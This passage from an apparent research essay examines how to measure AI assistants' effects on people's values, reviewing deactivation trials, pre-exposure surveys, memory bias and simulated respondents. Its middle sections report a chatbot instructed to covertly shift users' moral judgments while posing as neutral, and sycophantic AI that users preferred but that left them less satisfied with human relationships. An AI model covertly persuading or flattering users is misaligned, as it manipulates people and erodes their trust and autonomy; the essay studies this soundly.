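In the home-cooking example, users rated home cooking's importance at 3 out of 10 in December, while a random holdout rated it at 6. If the company now pays some users to go without the assistant for a month, their values may return to what they would have been had they never used it, stay as they are, or change to something else.

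| What happens | Never used it | Still using it | Gave it up | Effect of giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values return | 6 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Values persist | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Values move somewhere new | 6 | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| The assistant never had an effect | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Without a holdout or an earlier record, an analyst can't fill in the column for people who never used the assistant. The second and fourth rows then look the same, even though the assistant has permanently halved the importance people attach to home cooking in one and has had no effect in the other. A company that ran only the deactivation experiment could report zero effect in both cases, because the experiment can't detect an irreversible influence.

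A positive effect is also ambiguous. If former users give a rating of 9, the analyst can't tell whether it reflects their original view or a reaction against a year of burgers. People who give something up have memories and habits that people who never tried it lack. Alice may cook less well than she used to, and so value cooking less even after the assistant is gone. Or she may miss the convenience and notice for the first time how much work cooking is.

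There is some evidence that the experience of quitting a technology affects people, separately from the effect of not having it. In the election study, participants who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than controls after their accounts came back, and those who had left Instagram spent 15% less time there. They also trusted political information from the platform less, perhaps because time away had made them more aware of its poor quality. In the AI experiment, the group that had gone without ChatGPT remained less lonely after returning to it. If the absence of AI had been the only cause, the difference would probably have shrunk once they returned. They may have formed a habit of asking friends for help and kept it.

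Studies of adoption could help show whether the effects of starting and stopping mirror each other, but for Facebook they are hard to compare with studies of quitting. Allcott and colleagues compare their well-being result with work by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who used the gradual introduction of Facebook at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, while deactivation in 2020 improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. These figures can't establish how much of the harm quitting reverses, because one study covers students and the other adults of all ages, and because Facebook in 2004 had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users.

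Former users also live among people who haven't stopped. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with college students about TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm of being left out when others use a platform, the effect on welfare was negative, and large shares of active users would have preferred the platforms not to exist. A student can consistently prefer to stay on TikTok while her friends are there and wish that none of them were. A value-learning system that watched her scroll would learn only the first preference. A deactivation experiment that removed her alone would probably make her miserable and suggest that she valued TikTok highly. Asking her what she wanted for everybody would have revealed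 her wish that they all leave.

### Measurements that would tell the outcomes apart

The most direct solution is to add a preference record. If the company had asked the same people about home cooking in January, before they had the assistant, it could see whether their ratings had moved back towards their January ratings after a month without the assistant. But people's values also change for other reasons. In the earlier figures, the holdout's rating fell from 8 to 6 over the year without the assistant. A former user who now gives a rating of 6 has returned to the inaction baseline but not to her January rating, and only a holdout surveyed at the same time can show this.

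Repeated surveys during the absence would also show whether people's answers are still changing. If ratings rise from 3 to 4 after one month and 5 after two, stopping at one month would understate the change. If they jump to 9 in the first week and settle at 6, the early rating was a passing reaction. Zhao and colleagues surveyed people throughout the two weeks and found that the difference in daily social contact was still widening, so the full effect may have been larger than the average they reported. Paying different random groups to stay away for a month, six months and a year would show more reliably how the effect develops, though long absences are expensive. Even if ratings levelled off, that would not prove that people had returned to the baseline, since part of the technology's effect on them could be permanent.

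Researchers can also compare people by how long they have used the technology. In the AI experiment, participants with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness, whereas daily time spent with AI made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants may become a bigger part of people's routines over the years. But participants chose when to sign up, and those who did so early may differ from later users in their work, age or enthusiasm for technology. Any of these differences could explain the result.

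A company could remove that doubt at launch by choosing at random who gets the assistant in January, who gets it in July and who waits until the following year. At the end of December, everyone with the assistant would give it up for a month. During that month, the company could compare people who had used it for a year, for six months and not at all. Any remaining difference would estimate the second bracket. If the year-long users differed most from those still waiting, that would suggest a lasting influence that grows with use. The company could also survey everyone again after the users resumed. If the users' values quickly fell back to 3, their recovery would have depended on staying away.

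Researchers can survey existing users repeatedly, take the technology away for longer, and compare people by how long they have used it. But to measure the effects that remain after people stop, they need either a record from before those people started or a group randomly assigned to start later. Both are becoming harder to obtain for AI assistants in general. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks, it will be harder to study its effects by giving it to new users, so they expect deactivation experiments to become more necessary. The remaining non-users will also be less and less typical. Someone who has still never used an assistant several years from now may have no internet connection or may object to AI on principle, and neither is a good guide to what Alice would have wanted.

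## Experiments that record values before people talk to an AI

Unlike a deactivation experiment, a laboratory experiment can include a record of people's values from before the exposure being studied, at least when that exposure is short. Researchers ask people what they think, have them talk to an AI system, and then ask the same question again. The first answer may be only five minutes old, and most participants have used AI before, so it doesn't show what they would have valued without AI. The experiment can show whether one conversation changed their answers, and whether anyone could have detected the change without the first answer.

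### A chatbot with a hidden aim

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read about eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a father requiring his son to become a pilot. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), spoke for five minutes to a chatbot that replied in text, and then rated it again.

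For four of the acts, the chatbot was instructed to change the participant's rating. It tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. It presented itself as neutral, relied mainly on questions and comparisons, and never revealed which way it was pushing. It brought up matters such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role to make people stricter, and motives, pressure and ways of putting things right to make them more lenient. For the other four acts, a chatbot using the same model talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

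After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated all eight acts again. Only 26 of them had given the chatbot a rating below 5 to work on, so only those 26 experienced both directions of persuasion. These are their average ratings:

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
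| Chatbot talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

In both directions, the later ratings differed significantly from the first. The second and third ratings did not differ significantly from each other, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, although the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality. Its overall effect on punishment ratings was modest at first and had disappeared two weeks later, but by then the ratings had risen for the acts it had argued were worse. Some participants may therefore have changed how severely they described an act without much change in what they wanted done about it.

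Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. The ratings don't establish this, since a person can notice an attempt to influence them and still find that chatbot no more convincing than the other. The result does suggest that asking people which conversation was more persuasive would be a poor way to find out which one had changed their answers.

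Final ratings alone would also have hidden much of the change. The average of the two persuaded rows rose by only about half a point, from 5.34 to 5.82, because the low ratings rose by about 1.5 points while the high ones fell by 0.5. A baseline borrowed from other people would have been worse. In a pilot study, 42 online volunteers rated the same eight acts at about 4.8 on average, while the Hong Kong participants began at about 6. An analyst who compared the pilot with the final ratings would have seen a large shift, but that difference existed before anybody spoke to the chatbot.

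### Extreme ratings drift towards the middle

The first rating decided which way the chatbot pushed, so nearly all of its pushes were towards the middle of the scale. High and low ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, even if nothing has happened in between, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, somebody who would normally rate an act 4 may carelessly press 3. The chatbot then tries to raise the rating, and if the person gives their usual 4 the next time, the chatbot appears to have persuaded them.

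Write x for the first rating, m for the average rating and r for the correlation between two ratings when nobody tries to influence them. The expected second rating is then

m + r(x − m).

Suppose m is 5.5 and r is 0.8, which are plausible but invented values. After a first rating of 7.49, the expected second rating would be 7.09, almost exactly what Teng and colleagues observed after the lenient conversations. After a first rating of 3.19, it would be 3.65, which would account for over a third of the stricter shift but not the rest.

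The stable average for the comparison acts doesn't rule out regression to the mean. It started near the middle because it combined high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel. Teng and colleagues' overall persuasion index has a related weakness. A fall from 8 to 7 scores +0.125 for an act the chatbot discussed but −0.125 for a comparison act. Regression can therefore raise the persuasion score while leaving the comparison score near zero.

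Teng and colleagues reply to the objection by splitting the comparison acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, but ratings of the discussed acts did. The difference between discussed and comparison acts was significant in both directions, though only just in the lenient one (p = 0.045, against 0.008 in the stricter one). This answers the objection well for the immediate effect. People probably remembered the number they had just given, which would allow little regression in so short a time.

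The comparison works less well for the follow-up. By then, ratings of the comparison acts that had started above 5 had also fallen (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. They argue that the persuasion lasted, since the lenient ratings held steady over the same two weeks. But if the comparison ratings were falling during that time, the gap between the two sets was closing. Their test compares the second rating with the third, although whether the effect lasted depends on how far each set had moved since the first. The two-week result is therefore much less secure than the immediate one.

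The comparison chatbot also never mentioned the act in question. Five minutes of even-handed discussion with no hidden aim might also have softened extreme ratings. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random, whatever the first rating, would deal with both problems, because half of the people who started high would then hear arguments for going higher.

The sample was large enough to detect only large effects, so the reported effects may well be overestimates. Teng and colleagues report immediate effects of 1.58 standard deviations in the stricter direction and 0.74 in the lenient one. Dividing these shifts by the average spread of participants' ratings gives about 0.95 and 0.45. Even these smaller effects would be remarkable for a five-minute conversation, so the experiment is worth repeating with more participants.

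### Learning to prefer the chatbot

Much larger experiments have recorded a different kind of preference, whom people want to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, who worked with OpenAI, randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could select both a chatbot and a person.

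Over the month, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Each change was about 0.12 standard deviations. It depended heavily on what people had talked about:

| Daily topic | Chose a chatbot, before | Chose a chatbot, after | Chose a person, before | Chose a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
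| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial has no inaction baseline. The group that discussed non-personal topics comes closest. Its answers stayed steady, which suggests that neither the passage of a month nor being asked the same question again caused the shift.

Although Shi and colleagues assigned the topics at random, the groups already differed in the first survey. The personal group was about 11 percentage points more likely than the non-personal group to choose a chatbot at the start, and 24 points more likely at the end. If the groups were of similar size, chance alone would seldom produce so large an initial gap. Uneven losses may partly explain it, since over 60% of the 2,539 people enrolled dropped out or did not meet the trial's requirements. People who disliked discussing personal matters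 with a machine may have been especially likely to leave the personal group. Because the first survey had recorded people's initial answers, the researchers were able to adjust for them.

People's earlier choices also change how to interpret the shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues. In two of these, 944 people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

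But the reported group sizes show that about 68% of the AI group had preferred an AI before the conversation, so that share rose by only 2 points. In the other group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the difference therefore came from people whose preferences shifted towards strangers. They had found the strangers less judgemental than they expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. The comparison with the earlier choices is rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger".

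A group with no AI at all would give a clearer baseline, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. The researchers recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. Over three weeks, three of the groups held 12 conversations with an AI about personal problems, often ones where the user was considering something unwise. The AI affirmed the user's views in one group, was neutral in another and challenged the user's views in the third. The fourth group had no conversations.

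People rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask their assigned AI. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), although they spent about as much time with other people.

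Both effects compare flattering AI with neutral AI. The researchers tracked these outcomes every week, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. The flattering AI may have lowered people's satisfaction, the neutral AI may have raised it, or both. The effects are useful for choosing between designs, but they don't show how either group would have felt without the conversations.

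The record of earlier preferences was also flawed, because the first survey asked about seeking advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the particular chatbot each person was using. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore left the first answer out of their main analysis, but including it led to the same conclusion. Someone designing a preference record for use in five years is likely to run into this problem often, because they can't know what the later question will be.

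### Wanting more AI and wanting a different world

People who start confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend have changed what they want, but not necessarily what they think is right. The change may simply reflect experience. In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to the AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points out of seven, because they had learned, or thought they had learned, that it was better at this than they had expected. Ibrahim and colleagues also measured intellectual humility, which is closer to a moral quality, and found virtually no difference between the flattering and neutral groups (0.01 standard deviations).

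The evidence of moral and political change in these experiments comes from systems that pushed people in a chosen direction. Teng and colleagues gave their chatbot a hidden aim. They also cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. An ordinary assistant might also change moral views, but neither of the month-scale trials tested for that. A rating of one manager's favouritism is also not quite a measure of someone's values, because a person can care about fairness as much as before and still conclude, after five minutes of discussion, that this manager had an excuse.

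The personal group wanted more of the product on day 28 than on day 1, so even a change limited to AI use can mislead a company that retrains its product on new answers. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that 54.6% of 500 people preferred the flattering AI after trying all three styles. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. An AI trained to follow this choice would flatter people more, and the three-week results suggest that its users might be less satisfied with the people around them than users of a neutral system.

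### Asking people what they used to think

If nobody recorded Alice's views in January, the company could ask her in December what she wanted back then. But in psychologists' tests, people have answered such questions poorly.

Goethals and Reckman (1973), in an experiment described in PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, asked high-school students for their opinions on social issues, including busing children to school to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing with someone whom the researchers had secretly given strong arguments against the students' original view. The students changed their minds, and when they tried to recall their first answers, they tended to remember opinions close to their new ones. The planted speaker played much the same role as the Hong Kong chatbot, though Teng and colleagues did not ask people to recall their first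 ratings.

The result also held outside busing and group discussion. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites 1970 work by Bem and McConnell in which people recalled their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones even after a recent change. Wolfe and Williams, in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found the same thing with written arguments. Their two experiments involved more than 200 undergraduates, according to Jarrett (2017). The researchers asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, later gave them a one-sided text about it, and then asked for both their current and their original beliefs. Students who read a text against their own view were more likely to change their minds, and students' recollections of their original beliefs leaned towards their current ones.

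These errors can be hard to spot because people whose views haven't changed will usually describe their past views correctly just by reporting their present ones. A company could test its customers' memories on a question where opinions had stayed the same, find them accurate, and then rely on them for a question where the assistant had changed everybody's mind.

Let b be a person's earlier rating, c the current one and w the fraction of the distance from b to c by which memory has shifted. The remembered rating is b + w(c − b), so the change that the analyst calculates is

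(1 − w)(c − b).

The analyst sees half the true change if w is one half, and none of it if w is 1. In the home-cooking example, users' ratings fell from 8 to 3 over the year and the holdout's fell from 8 to 6. With w at one half, users would remember their earlier rating as 5.5 and the holdout would remember theirs as 7. Their apparent falls would be 2.5 and 1, so the assistant would seem to have lowered ratings by 1.5 points instead of 3. Comparing the two groups' December ratings directly avoids this error, so adding remembered baselines would make the holdout study less accurate.

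The company can't correct for this without knowing w, and measuring w requires comparing people's memories with answers they actually gave earlier. Results from studies of spanking or busing may not apply to home cooking. How much people's views change also varies by subject. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite Markus (1986) among the research showing that political positions are unstable over time, but add that Converse found "symbolic" attitudes much more stable than others, some of which varied almost at random. Party loyalty can last for decades, so a company might safely reconstruct someone's party from that person's memory but get their view of a particular policy badly wrong.

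People may not recognise a false record of their own views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of the answers participants had just given to political questions, then showed the answers back to them. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their attitudes then moved towards the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. Asking Alice whether her recorded January answers look right is therefore a weak check on the archive. If the assistant could edit the file before she saw it, she might accept the altered answers and come to agree with them.

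## Surveys and datasets collected before a technology spreads

People remember their earlier views poorly, so a company has to ask Alice about her values before she gets the assistant. In a laboratory, researchers can ask participants a few minutes before a conversation begins. Surveying a whole town or country is harder, because researchers have to know which technology is coming and ask people before it spreads.

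### Three towns and the arrival of television

In 1973, a team led by the Canadian psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams reached a town they called Notel just before it got television. McMillen describes it as the last major town in North America without reception in *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, a comic about the study. The team also studied two towns of similar size: Unitel, which received only the Canadian public channel CBC, and Multitel, which received American networks as well. They collected data in all three towns before Notel's reception began and again two years later. Williams published a book on the study in 1986. Her earlier conference paper appears in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*, edited by Steinbring and Granzberg (1980).

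To measure community life, the team listed each town's public places and events, from the curling club to individual funerals, and asked residents which ones they had taken part in over the past year. These are the average numbers for the 481 people who answered both times:

| Town | Television | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notel | None, then one channel | 65.3 | 50.2 | −15.1 |
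| Unitel | One channel throughout | 50.1 | 46.6 | −3.5 |
| Multitel | Several channels throughout | 44.7 | 41.2 | −3.5 |

Participation fell by 15.1 in Notel and by 3.5 in each of the other two towns. Williams thinks a recession explains why people everywhere visited fewer businesses. Subtracting the common fall leaves 11.6 that could be due to television. An analyst with only Notel's earlier record would have blamed television for the whole 15.1. An analyst who arrived after two years and had no earlier record would have made a worse mistake, because Notel's residents were still the most active of the three towns and television would have seemed harmless.

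The subtraction assumes that without television Notel would have changed as the other towns did. But both of those towns already had television, so neither shows how a town without it would have developed. If Notel would have fallen by the same percentage as the others, about 7%, rather than by the same number, the remaining effect is about 10. Television also reached only one town, so anything else that happened only in Notel would look like an effect of television, and surveying more residents would not solve this. Towns do change for other reasons, as in Unitel, where children's scores on a creativity test using line drawings rose significantly although its television had not changed.

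The results closest to values concern sex roles. Sixth and ninth graders rated from 1 to 7 how well certain behaviours described boys and girls of their age. After two years of television, Notel's children drew sharper distinctions between the sexes, but their descriptions of their parents did not change. The children answered anonymously, so the team could compare groups but not follow each child. Observers also recorded more physical and verbal aggression among Notel's children. The children lost their lead in thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, but the team found no effect on their vocabulary or spatial scores.

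The reading tests show that a study can miss an effect if it only follows the same people. Children who were in second and third grade before television arrived had lost no reading skill two years later. But the new third graders, who had been in first grade when it arrived, read worse than Notel's earlier third graders and worse than third graders in the other towns. Williams suggests that television mainly affected children who were still learning to read. A record of Alice and other adults could similarly miss how the assistant affects people who grow up with it. To detect such effects, the company would also have to survey new people as they reached the age at which it first surveyed the others.

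Once broadcasting began, nobody could add to the earlier record. Williams regretted not having tested first graders' vocabulary, because earlier research had found differences at that age, but the team had limited the number of tests in each grade. Olken notes that Robert Putnam, in his 2000 work on the decline of community life, relied on this one study for evidence that television caused people to participate less. Olken found a similar pattern in Indonesian villages, where each extra channel a village could receive was associated with about 7% fewer social groups.

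### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Generative AI reached nearly everyone in rich countries so quickly that no unexposed community like Notel was left to study, but a few surveys happened to be conducted before it spread. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, about ten months before the release of ChatGPT, with answers from 1,488 in July and August 2023. A survey company set quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted both samples to match the population.

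Respondents considered seven decisions, including whether to grant a loan, invite someone to a job interview, stop a medical therapy or release a prisoner. For each, they rated on a five-point scale how acceptable they would find it to leave the decision to an AI system. They also said how much control humans should have. Averaged over the seven decisions, some of the answers were:

| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
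|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is "not acceptable at all" | 23.87% | 30.09% |
| An AI decision is "definitely acceptable" | 13.07% | 10.47% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.04% | 25.52% |

Average acceptance fell significantly in four or five of the seven scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Nobody could have collected the first half of this preference record after November 2022.

Baumann and colleagues say that their study does not establish why opinion changed. The difference between the two waves combines several things:

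observed change = effect of generative AI + effect of other events + differences between the samples + changes in how people understood the question.

The Swiss survey shows only the combined effect of generative AI and everything else that happened over those 17 months, a rise of 6.2 percentage points in the share who found AI not acceptable at all. In the Notel study, television reached Notel and not the other towns, so researchers could subtract the changes that happened everywhere. The Swiss survey had no such comparison group. If a random group had somehow had no contact with generative AI, it would still have experienced the other events, and comparing it with everyone else in 2023 would have isolated the effect of generative AI.

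The second wave included only 54 people who had never heard of ChatGPT. With so few people, a figure near 30% for any one decision has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, twice the change in question. They also probably differed from other people in many ways, since they had missed the most discussed technology of the year. A larger group had heard of ChatGPT but never tried it. They still had some exposure to AI, because they had lived through a period in which the share of Swiss news coverage mentioning it tripled.

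### When a question changes its meaning

The last term in the equation is easy to overlook when the wording stays the same. Baumann and colleagues defined AI for respondents as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. They gave examples such as voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and told respondents not to think of systems like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. They still concede that the public's idea of AI may have changed between the survey waves.

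A person who was asked in 2022 about an AI system deciding on a loan may have pictured a credit-scoring formula. By 2023, the same person may have pictured a chatbot that invents facts. If she has always believed that unreliable machines shouldn't decide who gets a loan, her answer can change without any change in her values. The first wave included questions about how well people understood "artificial intelligence" and three related terms, which might have given some hint of changes in what people pictured. The second wave omitted those questions because the answers had correlated well with a more established measure of digital skills.

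Updating the wording creates the opposite problem, because people whose views haven't changed may answer the new question differently. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly giving half of a later sample the old definition and half a new one. Baumann and colleagues recommend varying definitions in future studies. Comparing the two halves shows how much the wording matters now, but not what people understood by the old wording years ago. To record that, the original survey could ask people to name an example of what they have in mind.

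Williams's team measured the same concept in each phase but updated the questions. They used interviews, local calendars and newspapers to make a new list of places and events for each town in each phase, because a list from 1973 would have missed any club founded later. Questions about "home cooking" may need similar care. By December, some of the assistant's users may count heating a meal kit as home cooking, while people in the holdout still take it to mean chopping vegetables. Part of the gap between the two groups' ratings would then come from their different definitions. Asking both groups how much they value preparing a meal from raw ingredients would help.

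### What different answers preserve

The Swiss survey records answers to fixed questions. These are cheap to collect and easy to compare across years, but a person who dislikes all the options can't say so. Fixed questions also let people call everything important, whereas a pairwise choice makes them give something up. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues provides a public dataset of such choices. Each hypothetical patient has eight characteristics, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. A participant who prefers a patient with three children to one who would gain ten more years of life reveals a trade-off that separate ratings of children and longevity might not show.

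Neither format records why someone answered as they did. Keswani and colleagues asked for reasons only at the end of the fifth session. The 132 people who completed it ranked the characteristics by importance and described their strategy in their own words. Free text can reveal considerations the researchers didn't think to include, but it is harder to compare between people, and the reasons people give may not be their actual reasons.

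Other datasets record people's ratings of conversations with AI. PRISM, the dataset behind the 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues mentioned earlier, links people's survey answers to their ratings of language models' replies. People are rating something they have just experienced, so they rely less on imagination than when they answer a question about a hypothetical loan. But they can't rate a conversation with an AI before they have had one, so these ratings can record preferences from before the next system, but not from before chatbots existed.

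### Noise and change

Repeated questions help to separate changes in people's values from inconsistent answers. Suppose that a person picks patient A with probability p in January and probability q in December. Two answers from January differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from December with probability 2q(1 − q). If the answers are independent, one from each month will differ with probability

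p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the average disagreement within a month, which is noise. The extra disagreement between months, (p − q)², comes from a change in the person. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, answers disagree 18% of the time within January, 42% within December and 66% between the two. Subtracting the average noise of 30% leaves 36%, or 0.6². If p and q are equal, the remainder is zero. Averaging the remainder over many people gives the mean squared change, but only if the record contains each question at least twice on each date. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would lead us to underestimate the noise. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent this by shuffling the order of the characteristics and which patient appeared on the left.

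They also looked for changes in how people decided. For each session, they fitted a statistical model that predicted a person's choices from the patients' characteristics. They then had the models from different sessions judge 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often they agreed, after allowing for agreement by chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. Dividing participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

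| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers to repeated cases | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers to repeated cases | 55 people | 153 people |

For the 55 people with unstable answers but stable models, the instability looks like noise. They kept weighing the same characteristics but wavered on hard cases. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable are harder to interpret. Their priorities may have changed, but a model fitted to about 60 careless answers will also differ between sessions, even if the person's priorities haven't changed.

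This matters for anyone who trains a system on old answers. Models trained on an individual's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people in the doubly unstable group than for those in the doubly stable one. In the unstable group, errors also generally grew as the model got older, even though the study lasted at most two weeks. Noise alone would make a model inaccurate from the start but wouldn't obviously make it worse over time, so some of these people's preferences were probably changing.

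### Choices that fit two values

Even stable choices can leave a person's values unclear. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. The patient may value being able to make an informed decision, or may prefer family doctors. As with Alice's burgers, both explanations fit every recorded choice, so a longer record of the same kind doesn't show which is right.

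A choice between a specialist who explains things and a family doctor who doesn't would help a great deal in showing which feature the patient values. Suppose the patient acts on the feature that matters to them 90% of the time. Choosing the specialist is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely if they value explanation as if they value having a family doctor, and two such choices give odds of 81 to 1. Ordinary purchases and clicks may rarely include choices like these, because features often come together in products, but an experimenter can create them deliberately. Apart from the repeated cases and attention checks, Keswani and colleagues drew each patient's characteristics independently at random, so no two characteristics consistently went together.

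Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how language models interpret an ambiguous record. They generated examples in which a user consistently chose options that combined a moral value, such as not harming others, with a superficial feature, such as formal language. After 5, 20 or 40 examples, the model had to predict whether the user would choose an option with only the value or one with only the feature. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average. When told to generalise the deeper value, they did so somewhat more often, but still less than half the time.

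The users in this test were invented, and nothing in the examples showed that the value was the real reason for their choices, so a model that guesses the reason was formal language can't be shown to be wrong. But if a future AI system is going to read Alice's records, its developers shouldn't expect it to find the moral reason behind her choices when a shallower one fits the records equally well. To tell the two apart, the system needs records that already include her stated reasons or cases where the two reasons would lead to different choices.

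### Older texts and simulated people

Where nobody took a survey in time, people still left letters, reviews, newspapers and forum posts. Text written before late 2022 is especially valuable because ChatGPT cannot have influenced it, though earlier recommender systems may have. But it is a poor sample of people's values. Enthusiasts write about cooking, while someone who makes dinner every night may leave no record of it. Writers also choose their subject and address an audience, so a later reader may not find an answer to a particular question and can't ask for one. The news archive that Baumann and colleagues searched is a good guide to what Swiss newspapers printed about AI, but finding out what readers thought still required a survey.

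Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they may be able to answer questions the writers never addressed directly. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, using pairs of short life stories that varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. In spring 2025, about 3,000 Americans read such pairs and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers later gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned those results from its training data.

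GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This sounds stranger than it is. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first story. Two randomly chosen people will agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

When 70% of people prefer one of two options, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a system that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 70% of the time. If the system identifies that favourite in only 90% of cases, it still agrees with a random person 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority preference in roughly 86% to 92% of pairs. For longevity and hardship at work, the two attributes they could measure precisely enough to compare, the model's dollar valuations were within 50% of the human ones.

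This is impressive evidence about averages, but it doesn't show that a model could answer for Alice. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't establish whether individuals' preferences can be recovered. The comparison was also with Americans in 2025, many of whom had already used generative AI, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could answer as Americans would have in 2019. Testing that would require answers from 2019 that had never appeared online, so a sealed preference record would be useful even to people who hope to replace it with simulation. If the model reproduced the sealed answers, researchers would have some reason to trust it on questions the record left out.

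The model's task would be harder if a company wanted it to stand in for a holdout, because it would have to simulate customers with and without the assistant and compare them. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that such a comparison is not really an experiment, because the model fills in details its instructions leave out and may do so differently for each treatment. In one of their examples, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to a health coach. The model may portray him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about exercise, but as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms.

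In the paper's notation, A is the treatment, L the characteristics the researcher specifies, X the person's full set of characteristics and Y the outcome. A randomised trial averages the outcome over P(X | L), so the population is the same in both groups. The simulation averages it over P(X | A, L), so the population can change with the treatment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keen cooks rate home cooking at 9 and reluctant ones at 3, and that the assistant has no effect on either. The model imagines that 70% of people without the assistant are keen cooks, but only 30% of those with it. The averages are then

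without the assistant: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2

with the assistant: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8.

The simulated assistant appears to lower ratings by 2.4 points, when it has only changed which people the model imagines.

Lin and colleagues detect this drift by asking simulated people about traits that the treatment could not have changed, such as their race. The company could ask its simulated people whether they were keen cooks as children. If the answers differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the model has simulated different kinds of people in each group. In tests with several language models, these differences were often large. In one test, a leading statement before a survey question changed the simulated respondents' background traits as well as their answers.

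To fix this, Lin and colleagues take one of the model's own answers about a trait, drawn from either group with equal probability, and add it to the simulated person's description in both groups. In the cooking example, half the simulated people in each group would then be keen cooks, both averages would be 6, and the false effect would disappear. In the experiments, this often reduced drift, especially when the added traits were closely related to the question. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes increased drift. Hidden differences may remain even when an estimate settles, and Lin and colleagues did not check the settled estimates against experiments on real people. I would use simulated respondents to test a holdout's questions, but not to replace the holdout.

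### Making a record that lasts

A preference record may have to serve people who never met its designers, so it needs more than a spreadsheet of ratings.

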